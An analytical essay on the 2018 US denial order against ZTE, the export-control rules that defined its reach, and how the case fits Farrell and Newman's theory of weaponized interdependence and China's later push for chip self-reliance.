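# The ZTE case in research on weaponized interdependence and technology chokepoints

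## What the United States cut off in 2018, and why ZTE stopped working

In April 2018, the US government barred ZTE, a large Chinese telecommunications company, from buying American technology. ZTE all but stopped operating until the government lifted the ban in July. The case has since become a standard example in research on weaponized interdependence, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's term for a state's use of its authority over the central points of a global economic network to coerce or spy on others. It became a standard example because an order signed by one official in Washington left a company with business all over the world unable to make its products. Analysts disagree about what kind of power this was and how far the shock changed Chinese policy, and both disputes depend on exactly what the order cut off.

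### From the Entity List to the denial order

ZTE (Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment) was founded in 1985, is based in Shenzhen, and makes network equipment and mobile phones. The law firm Steptoe, citing the company's website, reported that ZTE operated in 160 countries. It ranked second among Chinese telecommunications companies and fourth in the world, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary of Commerce Wilbur L. Ross, Jr. Announces $1.19 Billion Penalty* (2017).

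The department alleged that from January 2010 to April 2016 ZTE conspired to build and service networks in Iran with American equipment and software, in breach of a US embargo. ZTE had also made 283 shipments of controlled goods to North Korea. In November 2013, when an investigation was already under way, its managers planned to resume the Iranian shipments, and in early 2016 a 13-member team inside the company began destroying the evidence.

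In March 2016 the department put ZTE on the Entity List, a list of foreign parties to whom exports under US rules need a licence. The listing covered every item under those rules, and officials were to presume against granting any licence, according to the law firm Cooley's *US Restricts Exports and Reexports to Chinese Telecom Company ZTE*. These restrictions were nearly as severe on paper as those imposed two years later, but they hardly affected ZTE because within three weeks the department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued a temporary licence for nearly all exports to the two main ZTE companies. The bureau took both companies off the list in March 2017, according to the law firm Covington's alert, *Department of Commerce Activates Denial Order Against Chinese Telecommunications Company ZTE* (2018).

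The removal followed a guilty plea and a settlement. ZTE accepted about $1.19 billion in civil and criminal penalties, of which it had to pay $892 million and the Bureau suspended $300 million. It also accepted a seven-year Commerce Department denial order, which bars the named party from taking part in transactions in items covered by US export rules. The Bureau suspended the order too, on condition that ZTE committed no further violations and told the truth when asked.

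The breach that ended this probation concerned staff discipline. In letters of November 2016 and July 2017, ZTE told the US government that it had punished, or would punish, 39 employees for their part in the scheme. In February 2018 the Bureau asked for a status report. ZTE had never sent the promised letters of reprimand, and all but one of the employees had received their 2016 bonuses, according to the order printed in the Federal Register (2018). ZTE admitted the false statements but asked for time to investigate, arguing that a company would have no reason to risk a penalty that "would effectively destroy the Company" to save a few employees their bonuses. Richard Majauskas, the official who signed the order, replied that ZTE had taken irrational risks throughout the investigation. He reasoned that if $892 million had not made the company truthful, another $300 million was unlikely to.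 On 15 April 2018 he activated the denial order in full, to run until 13 March 2025.

ZTE (2018) protested that it had spent more than $50 million on export compliance in 2017 alone. By 10 May, the company was working with government departments to get the order changed or reversed (Fortune, 2018). Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, writes in *China’s New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* (2023) that President Donald Trump stepped in to help ZTE at the personal request of Xi Jinping, China's leader. Trump told the Commerce Department by tweet to find a way to get ZTE running again, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE* (2018).

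ZTE signed a new settlement on 7 June, and it was a harsh one. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Superseding Settlement Agreement*, ZTE had to:

- pay $1 billion and place another $400 million in escrow, on top of what it had paid in 2017;
- replace both companies' boards and dismiss everyone at or above the rank of senior vice president within 30 days;
- pay for a compliance coordinator, chosen by the Bureau and with at least six staff, for ten years;
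- disclose all Chinese government ownership and control, and publish the export classification of every part it used that fell under US rules;
- live under a fresh denial order, suspended for ten years, which the Bureau could activate after any new violation.

The Bureau of Industry and Security granted limited relief for some transactions in early July and ended the ban on 13 July, once ZTE had funded the escrow account, according to the Bureau's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018). Some in Congress thought this was too lenient, and the Senate's defence bill included a clause to reinstate the ban.

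### What the order covered

The order named two companies, ZTE Corporation and its subsidiary ZTE Kangxun, and barred them from taking part in any transaction in items "subject to" the Export Administration Regulations, the US rules for commercial and some military goods. It also barred everyone else, American or foreign, from supplying the two companies with such items, helping them obtain any, or servicing the ones they already had. The order's scope therefore depended on which items were subject to the regulations. Bureau of Industry and Security (2019), the official text of the rules, lists items that fall into four kinds.

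The first category is anything physically in the United States, wherever it came from. The second is anything of US origin, wherever it is now, so a Hong Kong distributor with American chips in its warehouse was barred from selling them to ZTE, just as the manufacturer was. Foreign-made goods can also be covered, under either the de minimis rule or the foreign direct product rule. Some of the scholarship on the case treats these two rules as one, though they work quite differently.

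Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made item is subject to US controls when its controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value. That share was 25 percent for most goods going to China in 2018, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, although some military and encryption items had a lower threshold or none. American content counts as controlled only if it would need a licence for the destination country, and many ordinary commercial parts need none for China.

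In a hypothetical example, a Japanese firm builds $70 worth of American parts into an optical module and wants to sell it to ZTE for $200. If $60 of those parts would need a licence for export to China, the controlled share is 60/200, or 30 percent. That is above the threshold, so the module is subject to US rules and the firm may not sell it to ZTE. If only $40 of the parts would need a licence, the share is 20 percent, so the module is outside US rules and the firm may sell it, even though it contains the same value of American parts.

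The foreign direct product rule depends on how a product was made. Suppose engineers used American software to design a third module that has no American parts. Its de minimis share is zero, because the Bureau of Industry and Security does not count technology used to design or produce a foreign item as content of that item. Only the direct product rule could bring the module under control, and in 2018 that rule was narrow. Under the bureau's *General prohibitions and determination of applicability*, the item had to be the direct product of sensitive American technology or software, or of a plant built on such technology, and the item itself had to be under national-security controls. A foreign chip that was not under those controls fell outside the rule, even if its designers had relied heavily on American software.

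Within these limits, the ban was nearly total. The regulations offer no standing exceptions to a denial order. A second Wiley Rein alert, *Commerce Suspends Export Privileges of Chinese Telecom Giant ZTE*, pointed out that American firms could not supply even common off-the-shelf parts and commercial software. Pending orders had no grace period, and the ban covered updates and patches for equipment ZTE had already sold. Covington told its clients that they could still trade with ZTE in goods with no link to US jurisdiction, and that ZTE affiliates not named in the order could still buy American goods if they did not act for the two named companies or pass the goods on to them.

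### Why production stopped

If non-American goods were still lawful, why did ZTE not simply buy those? The usual answer starts from an estimate that Reuters published on the day the ban became public: American companies supplied 25 to 30 percent of the components in ZTE's equipment. (The resemblance to the 25 percent threshold is a coincidence. One figure describes ZTE's purchasing and the other is a legal test for a single foreign-made product.)

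Losing an estimated quarter of its components cost ZTE far more than a quarter of its output, because it could not ship a phone without an essential part such as the processor. Qualcomm and Intel supplied chips, and Acacia and Lumentum supplied optical parts. Fortune (2018) described some of the American components as central to ZTE's products. The law firm BakerHostetler also lists Corning's glass for the phones. ZTE's access to Android, the Google operating system on its handsets, was also in doubt.

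Oclaro, an American maker of optical components, depended on ZTE in turn, but it stood to lose only one large customer, while ZTE stood to lose its business. Freifeld, Stecklow and colleagues (2018) reported in *U.S. ban on sales to China's ZTE opens fresh front* that Oclaro had earned 18 percent of its revenue from ZTE in the 2017 fiscal year and that its shares fell 14 percent on news of the ban.

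Allen goes further, writing that many American chips "are specified in international telecommunications technical standards", so that ZTE had no viable alternative to them. If that were right, no rival supplier could have helped, however capable, and the American position would have rested on something close to an industry rule. But Allen names no such standard, and the claim is odd, because a telecommunications standard normally specifies how equipment must behave and leaves manufacturers to choose chips that meet the requirement. A standard can favour a company whose patents it draws on without prescribing that company's chips.

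*The Wake-Up Call for China's Chip Industry*, published after the ban by the Chinese business magazine Caixin Global, attributes the dependence to China's inability to make good enough chips and does not mention standards. Zhu Jing of the Beijing Semiconductor Industry Association told the magazine that imports made up as much as 95 percent of the high-end processors, programmable chips and chip-design software used in China, and that domestic processors were only 30 to 50 percent as efficient as Intel's. Even with the production process it had just mastered, the country's leading chip manufacturer was at least five to ten years behind its foreign competitors.

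Caixin's account is the better supported of the two, but it is about Chinese suppliers, and ZTE could also have looked to Taiwan, South Korea, Japan or Europe. The main obstacle was probably lack of time. The ban took effect at once and lasted 88 days by Caixin's count. A manufacturer that changes the main chip in a base station has to redesign and retest the product, and few could do so in three months with no warning. The halt is therefore good evidence that ZTE could not replace its American parts quickly, but much weaker evidence that nobody could ever have replaced them.

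### A punishment that became a bargaining matter

The order's stated reasons all concern ZTE's conduct: the false letters, the destroyed evidence and the earlier lies to investigators. Its text does not support reading it as the first step in a campaign to hold back Chinese technology. Covington noted that the prohibitions followed the standard language for such orders. They singled out no class of technology, and ZTE's Chinese competitors could still buy the same chips from the same American firms. Allen, who thinks the episode transformed Chinese thinking, also considers it ordinary enforcement, in which the most extreme penalties usually go to companies that offend again after pleading guilty. When the ban ended, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018) described the settlement's purpose as "to modify ZTE's behavior".

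Some observers doubted at the time that the ban was separate from the trade dispute. Chandler (2018), in *The U.S.-China Face-off*, wrote that it had nothing to do with trade "in theory". Reuters' *ZTE tells suppliers China trade row may be factor in US ban* (2018) reported that a ZTE representative had suggested to suppliers that the dispute may have played a part, though ZTE had an obvious interest in saying so. The Bureau could have collected the suspended $300 million or activated a shorter ban, but it chose the most severe option in the middle of a trade quarrel. The ban's end was more openly political, since Trump reopened a closed enforcement case as a favour to Xi. The fairest description is that officials imposed the order as a punishment and that Trump and Xi then treated it as something to bargain over. Whatever the officials had intended, the ban had by then made plain the power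 to stop a company by cutting off its suppliers, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect.

Controls with wider aims came later:

- 2019: the Trump administration barred American companies from supplying Huawei, ZTE's larger Chinese rival, without export licences, as CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* recounts.
- 15 May 2020: Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) extended the foreign direct product rule to certain foreign-made items bound for Huawei.
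- 17 August 2020: a further rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) revised that control and added more Huawei affiliates to the Entity List.
- 7 October 2022: the Biden administration restricted advanced AI chips and chipmaking technology for China as a whole, whoever the buyer. These are the October 7 controls, which the Commerce Department tightened on 17 October 2023.

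## What weaponized interdependence claims, and how far ZTE fits it

Farrell and Newman set out their theory in *Weaponized Interdependence*, published in *International Security* in summer 2019. ZTE had reopened a year earlier, and they gave it only a few sentences in their conclusion. Whether the ban fits their theory depends largely on what counts as a hub.

### Why networks concentrate, and who can use them

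In the article, Farrell and Newman argue against liberal scholars of globalization, above all Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye. Those scholars hold that global networks make countries depend on one another, that several hubs compete, and that lopsided networks even out with time. Farrell and Newman think the important networks become more lopsided as they grow.

The reasoning comes from network theory. A network is made up of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. Newcomers are slightly more likely to connect to a node that already has many ties, and over time that bias gives a few nodes an enormous share of the connections. Many services also become more useful as more people use them, and firms at the centre see more business and learn faster. Once a hub exists, few users can leave it on their own without losing out, so a challenger has to persuade many of them to move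 together.

SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to send each other payment instructions, grew into a hub in this way. A group of European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system owned by one New York bank. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, and by 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries did.

A state with power over a hub can use it in two ways. It can collect information from what flows through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer can watch everybody. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Either use requires physical or legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions (laws, agencies, regulators) that can act on that authority.

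"Weaponized Interdependence" tests its argument on SWIFT and the internet. The United States and its European allies together had authority over SWIFT and the institutions to use it, so they could watch payments and exclude banks as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States had authority over the main companies and much of the cabling, and it spied on a vast scale. But it had no institutions for making American internet companies cut other countries off, so it had the panopticon effect without the chokepoint effect. The same country had different powers in the two networks, which is the article's best evidence that the theory adds something to the familiar point about America's size and wealth.

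Farrell and Newman also exclude oil from the theory because it has too many sellers for any single point of control. They distinguish their subject from bilateral dependence, in which one country relies on another for a good and has no ready substitute. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2021 book he edited with them, the political scientist Daniel Drezner writes that this distinction matters because a country can get out of a two-party dependence more easily than out of a whole network. A buyer that depends on one seller can look for another, but switching doesn't help if the other sellers depend on the same hub.

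### What the 2019 article does with ZTE

Farrell and Newman did not use chips as a test case. In a footnote, they call their evidence on supply chains "anecdotal" and cite a news report about Huawei. They mention ZTE at the end of the paper to illustrate how targets respond. They write that the decision to exclude the company "appears to have precipitated a major reconsideration" in Beijing of China's reliance on foreign chipmakers. They cite a Financial Times report from June 2018 and a study of European sanctions on Russia for this claim.

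They then say that the Chinese response "surely" includes efforts to reduce bilateral vulnerabilities of the kind that older liberal accounts emphasized, and that it "may also" require rearranging whole networks of supply chains. They were therefore surer of the bilateral reading, even though they had the most reason to claim ZTE as a case of network power.

Farrell went further in a later article for a general audience, Good Authority's *Bolton alleges that Trump helped out China's leader on ZTE*. He wrote that the order can be seen as an example of weaponized interdependence, with technology supply as the network, but he did not say which firm or institution was the hub.

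### Was there a hub?

The other parts of the theory fit the ban well. The order covered American goods in any warehouse in the world, so authority was not in doubt. The institutions were stronger than in the SWIFT case, since one official could sign the order without asking any ally. The panopticon effect, however, played no visible part in the ban. The Bureau of Industry and Security learned by asking ZTE that the company had not disciplined its staff. The compliance coordinator later let the Bureau see inside the company, but that access came from a settlement, not from the Bureau's position in a network.

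The hub is the doubtful part. A reasonable test is whether the target could lawfully have gone to a third country instead. Iran could not do so when it lost access to the dollar, because banks everywhere needed dollars and would not risk losing them. ZTE could. In 2018 the rules left many foreign-made components outside American control, and what kept ZTE from using them was probably the time it takes to redesign a product. That is bilateral dependence, or something close to it. (Strictly, even that term is too broad, since the ban fell on one company and other Chinese firms went on buying American chips.)

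A hub is something that most of a network relies on. ZTE bought 70 percent of its smartphone chips from Qualcomm, according to the online journal Knowledge at Wharton, but that figure shows only how much ZTE relied on Qualcomm. Android is a better candidate for a hub, because buyers want the operating system with the most apps, and developers write apps for the system with the most buyers. This is the kind of self-reinforcing growth that Farrell and Newman describe. Android ran ZTE's phones but not its network equipment, however, so it cannot account for the whole shutdown.

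For chips themselves there are measurements. Beaumier and Cartwright (2024), in *Cross-Network Weaponization in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, split the industry into four networks: design, raw materials, manufacturing equipment and assembled chips. They then scored each country's weight in each network with a simple sum:

S_i = Σ_j x_ij

Here x_ij is the value of trade between country i and country j, and S_i is the sum of x_ij over all of country i's partners. A country that exports $30 billion of chips to one partner and $20 billion to another has an export score of $50 billion. Citations between patents replace trade values for design, which customs officers cannot count.

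The United States was not a hub in the trade of assembled chips. It took part in 13 percent of that trade worldwide in 2019, compared with 53 percent for China. (Each transaction counts for both partners, so the shares add up to more than 100.) These figures understate the role of American firms, because a chip designed in California and shipped from a factory in Taiwan counts as Taiwanese trade. American chip companies had half the world market by sales. But their strongest position was in design. American firms held over 95 percent of the market for chip-design software, and companies in other countries cited American patents almost three times as often as patents from Japan, which came second.

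Beaumier and Cartwright discuss Huawei rather than ZTE, but their account suggests where ZTE belongs. When the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, Huawei lost its American suppliers but kept buying from foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) in Taiwan and South Korea. In 2020 the Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that those foundries made for Huawei with American software or technology. The foundries had to choose between Huawei and their American tools, and they dropped Huawei. Huawei's chairman put the cost at about $30 billion a year, and the company fell from second place in world smartphone sales to below fifth.

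Beaumier and Cartwright call this cross-network weaponization, in which a state uses its hub in one network, here design, to make the leading players in another network exclude the target. It fits Farrell and Newman's theory far better than the ZTE ban does, because Huawei lost its alternative suppliers as well as its American ones. The ZTE order had much the same limits abroad as the 2019 listing of Huawei, which Beaumier and Cartwright consider a failure.

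Yet Huawei kept operating after the US restricted its supplies, while ZTE had to stop. Part of the reason is legal, since the denial order against ZTE left less room for exceptions than Huawei's placement on the Entity List. The rest is due to differences between the companies. Huawei designed many of its own chips through a subsidiary, HiSilicon, and could still have them made in Taiwan. According to ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, it had also had more than six years to prepare "spare tires" for a cut-off. America's place in the chip networks can hardly have changed much between the ZTE order in April 2018 and Huawei's listing in May 2019, so a theory about hubs cannot explain the different outcomes.

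A dispute between Japan and South Korea suggests that ZTE might have found other supplies if it had had more time. In July 2019 Japan tightened export controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. Reports at the time put Japan's share of world production at 70 percent for one chemical and 90 percent for the other two, at least as large as Qualcomm's share of ZTE's phone chips. Beaumier and Cartwright recount that South Korea bought from China and Belgium and built up its own purification capacity, while some Japanese firms moved production abroad to keep their customers. By 2021 South Korea's chip exports were within about 1 percent of their 2018 level. The dispute shows that buyers can find alternatives even where a very large market share suggests a chokepoint. The comparison with ZTE is imperfect, because it is easier to change the source of a chemical than the processor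 around which engineers have designed a phone.

Malkin and He (2024), in *The geoeconomics of global semiconductor value chains*, describe American power in chips without choosing between hub and pair. They trace it to extraterritoriality, which in their account combines a strong position in the supply chain, laws that reach abroad, and alliances. The first two affected ZTE in 2018, but alliances hardly mattered because the suppliers it could not do without were American.

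They matter much more when the target is a whole industry. A writer in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, likens the chip supply chain to a Roman formation of interlocked shields, with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and Germany each holding one. In *Transmitting Weaponized Interdependence*, Bai asks how American pressure travels through South Korean memory-chip makers that are themselves chokepoints. *Out of Control*, an article on the foreign direct product rule, criticizes the rule's legal reach and argues that it now covers products nobody has identified as a security threat.

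The ZTE ban was mostly a case of bilateral dependence, enforced through laws with unusual reach. Chinese policy in the following year addressed both dependence on one country and dependence on a shared hub. *Seizing Core Technologies* (Segal, 2019) describes a strategy that combined "core technologies" made at home with more varied access to foreign ones. Varying suppliers is a sensible response to dependence on one country, but it does little when all the suppliers rely on the same hub, as Huawei found a year later.

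### What the leverage achieved

Drezner uses ZTE as an example of a government using a power it did not understand. He writes that the Trump administration's measures threatened to bankrupt ZTE and the Russian aluminium company Rusal, and that the administration "neither anticipated nor intended" either outcome. He sees both cases as examples of how easily governments abuse this kind of leverage.

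Drezner's description probably suits the president better than the officials under him. "Not intended" is plausible, at least for the White House, since Trump set about rescuing the company within weeks. "Not anticipated" is harder to accept, because the Bureau went ahead after ZTE had warned that the penalty would destroy it. Farrell recalls that no one believed ZTE could survive without American suppliers. The officials knew what the order would do to ZTE, but there is less sign that anyone had planned for Beijing's response.

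The United States got a lot from ZTE, as the June settlement shows. If the aim was to punish a company and change its behaviour, the threat worked, and lifting the ban was part of how it worked.

The ban worked much less well as pressure on China. Farrell and Newman expect a state that controls a chokepoint to extract concessions from others, but in this case Washington made the concession. By Farrell's account, people widely believed that Trump had relented to keep China in the trade talks, over the objections of his own advisers. Farrell suggests that John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser, and William Barr, the attorney general, were probably concerned that yielding had weakened the force of American law abroad. He also quotes a former Obama official who worried that other governments would now respond to an American prosecution by imposing a tariff, then offer to lift it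 if the prosecution were dropped. The United States had the institutions it needed to impose the ban, but they did not prevent the president from giving it up. The 2019 theory addresses whether a state can use a hub to apply pressure, but does little to explain whether the state can sustain that pressure.

In their September 2019 article *Weaponized Globalization*, Farrell and Newman warned that Trump might ease restrictions on Huawei in exchange for trade concessions, much as he had done with ZTE. The 2020 rule tightened them instead.

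### From ZTE to China's own chokepoints

Farrell and Newman have since made chips, once marginal to their theory, central to it. Their *Underground Empire* (2023) names semiconductor supply chains, alongside fibre-optic cables and payment systems, as networks that "converge on the United States". It also describes a less visible network of intellectual property and expertise beneath world trade, which is close to what Beaumier and Cartwright measured as design. This is a stronger claim than they made in 2019, and the Huawei rule of 2020 supports it better than the ZTE ban does. Like Drezner, Farrell and Newman doubt that the United States had a plan. They write that it "stumbled" on its power after the attacks of September 2001 and never quite noticed what it was becoming.

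Farrell and Newman's 2025 *Foreign Affairs* cover essay, *The Weaponized World Economy*, is about what happens when others weaponize interdependence as the United States has. They call the measures against ZTE and Huawei China's "real wake-up call" and trace China's controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, motors and weapons, back to them. They see the "framework deal" that Washington announced with China in June 2025 as the true start of an age in which such measures are used against the United States.

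China's position in rare earths fits the theory better than America's position in chips did in 2018. China dominates the refining of rare earths, so a manufacturer that buys magnets from a third country often still depends on Chinese material. China has less leverage in chips. Beaumier and Cartwright cite an estimate that it produces 64 percent of the world's silicon, but most of what it exports is low-grade, and it buys purified silicon back from South Korea and Germany. They note in passing that export controls on rare earths would serve China better.

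In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths. In October its commerce ministry announced that certain goods made abroad would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value, or if their makers had used Chinese rare-earth technology. These conditions mirror the American de minimis and foreign direct product rules, though the 0.1 percent threshold is far below the American 25 percent. In November 2025, under a truce with Washington, the ministry suspended the October measures for a year but left the April licensing requirements in place.

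The idea of withholding rare earths does not come from the ZTE case. Drezner points out that China cut off exports to Japan during a dispute in 2010, eight years before the ZTE ban. The legal form is newer, with its licences and its claim over goods made in other countries, but the 2020 rule against Huawei is a closer model for it than the ZTE ban. ZTE probably contributed more to China's motive for the controls than to their design. The 2010 dispute is also a warning to Beijing, because Drezner judges that it weakened China's ability to coerce in the long run.

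## How the ban changed Chinese policy, and how strong the evidence is

China had wanted to replace foreign chips for years before the ban. Its main industrial plan, Made in China 2025, dates from 2015, and the accompanying roadmap called for Chinese products to replace imports in key industries by 2025. The ban therefore cannot have given Beijing the idea, but it may have changed how much the leadership wanted to replace foreign chips, and why.

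The boldest claim comes from Allen's 2023 report for CSIS, which dates the turn in China's chip strategy to the ZTE ban of April 2018 rather than to the export controls of October 2022. Before the ban, he writes, a home-grown chip industry was one of many "nice to have" economic goals, and afterwards it was an urgent matter of national security. The date matters to his argument that the later controls had few added downsides for Washington. Allen admits that the leadership's decisions are hard to follow, because Beijing became more secretive about industrial policy after Made in China 2025 caused an outcry abroad. He relies on public evidence from official research into China's weak points, speeches, and changes in policy and spending.

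### What the leaders said

The plainest statement Allen quotes is from Tan Tieniu, then deputy secretary general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who addressed the standing committee of China's legislature in late 2018. Tan told the members that the ban on ZTE showed why China needed its own core technologies, and that the country must "avoid repeating this disaster". DigiChina's *China's Efforts to Build the Semiconductors at AI's Core* took the speech as confirmation that American actions had strengthened Chinese resolve. The speech is good evidence of what the legislators heard, but much weaker evidence of what Xi had decided, because Tan was a scientist lecturing on AI and not a member of the leadership.

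For evidence of Xi's own thinking, Allen relies on a remark that protectionism was forcing China to take the road of self-reliance. He dates it to November 2018 and says that state media cut the word "self-reliance" from their international editions. Both details are doubtful, because China Daily, a state newspaper published in English, reported the remark from a tour of Heilongjiang province on 26 September in *Xi stresses nation's self-reliance*. Xi complained that key technologies were getting harder to obtain, but he was also talking about food and manufacturing, and the South China Morning Post took "protectionism" to mean the American tariffs.

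Xi's remarks in April 2018 support Allen's argument better than those Allen chose. On a tour within two weeks of the ban, Xi recalled how China had built its atomic and hydrogen bombs and its first satellite in hard times, and said that it must now "cast aside illusions and rely on ourselves", according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. Allen finds this comparison with the nuclear programme only in a speech from September 2020. On 23 April 2018 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, also discussed redoubling work on key technology, according to the state magazine Beijing Review.

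But Xi had been saying similar things for years. In April 2016 he called foreign control of core technology "our greatest hidden danger", in a speech excerpted by the newsletter Sinocism. Chinascope, which translates Chinese media, reports that he spoke as early as 2013 of areas "where our necks can be choked", the image behind the Chinese word for chokepoint. Quotations can therefore show that Xi was worried in April 2018, but not that he had become more worried.

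### Where the money went

The best-known source of state money for chips is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. Allen writes that Beijing launched it in 2014 with $21 billion and renewed it in 2019 with another $35 billion. His second figure looks too high. The Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES found the new fund in China's company register in October 2019 with 204.15 billion yuan ($28.9 billion). Fortune (2024) gives almost the same sum for the 2019 round and 138.7 billion yuan ($19.5 billion) for the 2014 round.

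A more serious problem for Allen's argument is that the increase was already under way before the ban. In November 2017 Chu and Shen, in *China Big Fund planning second round of support for local IC sector*, reported that the fund had raised an estimated 150 to 200 billion yuan for its second round. Firstpost, an Indian news site, reported in April 2018 that the round had closed in March. That may have been premature, since South China Morning Post's *China completes second round of US$29 billion Big Fund* reports that fundraising finished only in July 2019. The final sum was about 2 percent above the top of the range that Chu and Shen had given five months before the ban, so the Big Fund shows little sign that the ban led Beijing to spend more.

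The ban may have had more effect on how the money was meant to be spent. According to the market researcher TrendForce, about 67 percent of the first round went into chip manufacturing and only 6 percent into equipment and materials. In April 2018, Firstpost's sources said that leaders rattled by the trade dispute and the ZTE case wanted the fund to spend more on domestic chip design and less on overseas deals. By July 2019, the South China Morning Post expected the second round to favour design, materials and equipment. This matches the shift Allen describes, from whatever was most profitable to whatever China could not make for itself. Still, these reports describe what the fund's backers intended, and its actual investments may have differed.

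Allen also points to Document No. 8, a policy that China's cabinet, the State Council, issued in July 2020. It exempts most chip companies from most import duties and profit taxes, in some cases for ten years, and treats imported chipmaking equipment as a temporary necessity. Allen cites an analysis by Tai Ming Cheung, Barry Naughton and Eric Hagt, who thought the policy amounted to "unlimited support" for chip projects. However, its timing makes it weak evidence about ZTE, because it came more than two years after the ban and only two months after Washington extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei's chips. Allen thinks Beijing set the new strategy in motion soon after the ban and only wrote it down in 2020, which is possible but can't be established from a document issued that July.

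Stockpiling is stronger evidence. Chip executives told CSIS that Chinese customers were buying far more chips and equipment than they needed, which suppliers called "non-market demand". Stockpiling foreign chips does little to make a company more competitive, but it helps a great deal if the company expects to lose its supplier. The stockpiles are therefore a sign of fear and not just of ambition, a distinction Allen's argument needs. However, he does not say when the stockpiling happened, and Huawei's troubles would have produced the same behaviour.

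### The 35 chokepoints

Allen's evidence of official research is a series of 35 articles in Science and Technology Daily, a newspaper under China's science ministry. Ben Murphy studied the series for CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Chinese officials often complain that others control the country's "key and core technologies", but they rarely say which technologies or who controls them. The newspaper's reporters were more specific. For each article, they took one technology in which China depended on foreigners and asked Chinese experts what had held the country back. Every article except the one on stainless steel for rocket engines identifies the leading foreign suppliers or at least their home countries.

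The series ran from 19 April to 3 July 2018, according to the article dates in Murphy's appendix, *Key Details of the 35 "Chokepoint" Technologies*. It opened four days after Majauskas signed the order, with an article on the photolithography machines that print circuits onto silicon, and an article about ZTE's chips followed the next day. The Register, a technology news site, also dates the series from April to July, but Allen puts it in July 2018.

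The earlier date partly supports Allen, because it ties the series closely to the ban. But he also writes that the government "immediately began commissioning research", and a newspaper article published four days after the ban is not commissioned research. The best-documented case of that came much later. Laha (2023) recounts in *Chokepoint Consortium* that China's National Natural Science Foundation invited proposals on the chokepoint problem on 24 April 2019. The funding was small for a national emergency, at 250,000 yuan ($35,000) for the main project and 160,000 yuan for each of five smaller ones. The foundation had acted faster in 2017, when it called for research on America's withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement 22 days after Trump announced it. Laha thinks the drive for self-reliance gained real momentum only in December 2018, when Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou,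 was arrested in Vancouver.

The list, which CSET's *Summary of Chokepoints* prints in full, is much broader than the ZTE case. Murphy's appendix gives chips or semiconductors as a use for only seven of the 35 items:

- photolithography machines
- microchips
- chip-design software
- photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in printing circuits
- microspheres
- ultra-precision polishing
- scanning electron microscopes

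One could add radio-frequency chips, which Murphy lists under mobile phones. The others include steel for aircraft landing gear, cutters for maintaining railway track, bearings for tunnel-boring machines and underwater connectors. For ten of the items, all the leading suppliers listed in the appendix are outside the United States, mostly in Japan and Europe. The American order against ZTE had led reporters to look for China's vulnerabilities to suppliers from any foreign country.

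Murphy finds that many Chinese companies, including state-owned ones, chose foreign parts because they doubted the quality of domestic ones. A Chinese oil company told one supplier that firms like it "wouldn't dare to use" a domestic underwater connector, since a failure would be so expensive. Banks, telecommunications companies and electric utilities would not consider Chinese database software. Some robotics firms preferred second-hand foreign robots to new Chinese ones. Many of the experts worked for would-be Chinese suppliers, which had reason to blame timid customers and ask for state help, so their accounts may be biased. But the customers' doubts had some basis. Chinese high-pressure pumps, for example, failed after one or two months, while foreign ones lasted one or two years.

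If Murphy is right, China's own companies had been resisting Beijing's policy, and the ban gave them a reason to reconsider by showing that Washington could cut off even reliable foreign parts overnight. It is unclear how long that effect would last. An engineer whom the newspaper consulted about chip-design software predicted that a short ban would achieve little, because Chinese users would pirate the foreign programs and wait for it to end.

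### Half a million newspaper articles

Finding out whether official concern grew in 2018, and not just whether it existed, requires counting. *Driven to Self-Reliance* (Tan, Dallas, Farrell and Newman, 2025) does this on a large scale. It also fills a gap in Farrell and Newman's 2019 theory, which explains where the power in a network lies but not when the targets of that power notice it.

Tan and colleagues answer with the idea of a knowledge shock, an unexpected event that shows a state something new about the risks or gains of depending on others' technology. Such dependence is hard to assess in advance because a crucial component may lie deep inside a product that thousands of specialists built. The parts of a government also have to agree. In China, the military and the main planning agency tended to stress security, while the commerce and foreign ministries tended to stress the benefits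 of trade. A shock gives the leadership an example that everyone has seen and can unite around. Tan and colleagues identify two such shocks. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how American technology companies helped their government spy, and in April 2018 the United States imposed the ban on ZTE.

They collected articles published between 2005 and 2021 from a database of over 650 Chinese newspapers, selecting those with "innovation", "technology" or "science and technology" in the title. This gave them 482,220 articles. The published abstract gives the number as "over half a million", which Farrell has since corrected. They then measured how often certain terms appeared each month. Their "decoupling" theme consists of four terms: "chokepoint", "self-reliance", "indigenous research" and "technological independence and strengthening".

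The theme first rose in April 2018. Before then, only newspapers concerned with security had shown much interest in it, and only occasionally. Afterwards it spread to general dailies, economic and industry papers, and specialized publications. Some of these papers are written for officials, such as the Study Times, which the Party's training school publishes for its cadres. It called the ban the biggest alarm for China's industrial and technological security since the country began opening its economy. Mentions of "international cooperation" and "external liberalization" levelled off from 2018 and then fell.

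The events of 2016 make the result more convincing. Anyone in Beijing who read that year's Entity List restrictions could have learned what Washington was able to do. But the temporary licence kept ZTE in business, and there was no comparable alarm in the newspapers. The threat seems to have drawn their attention only when ZTE actually shut down.

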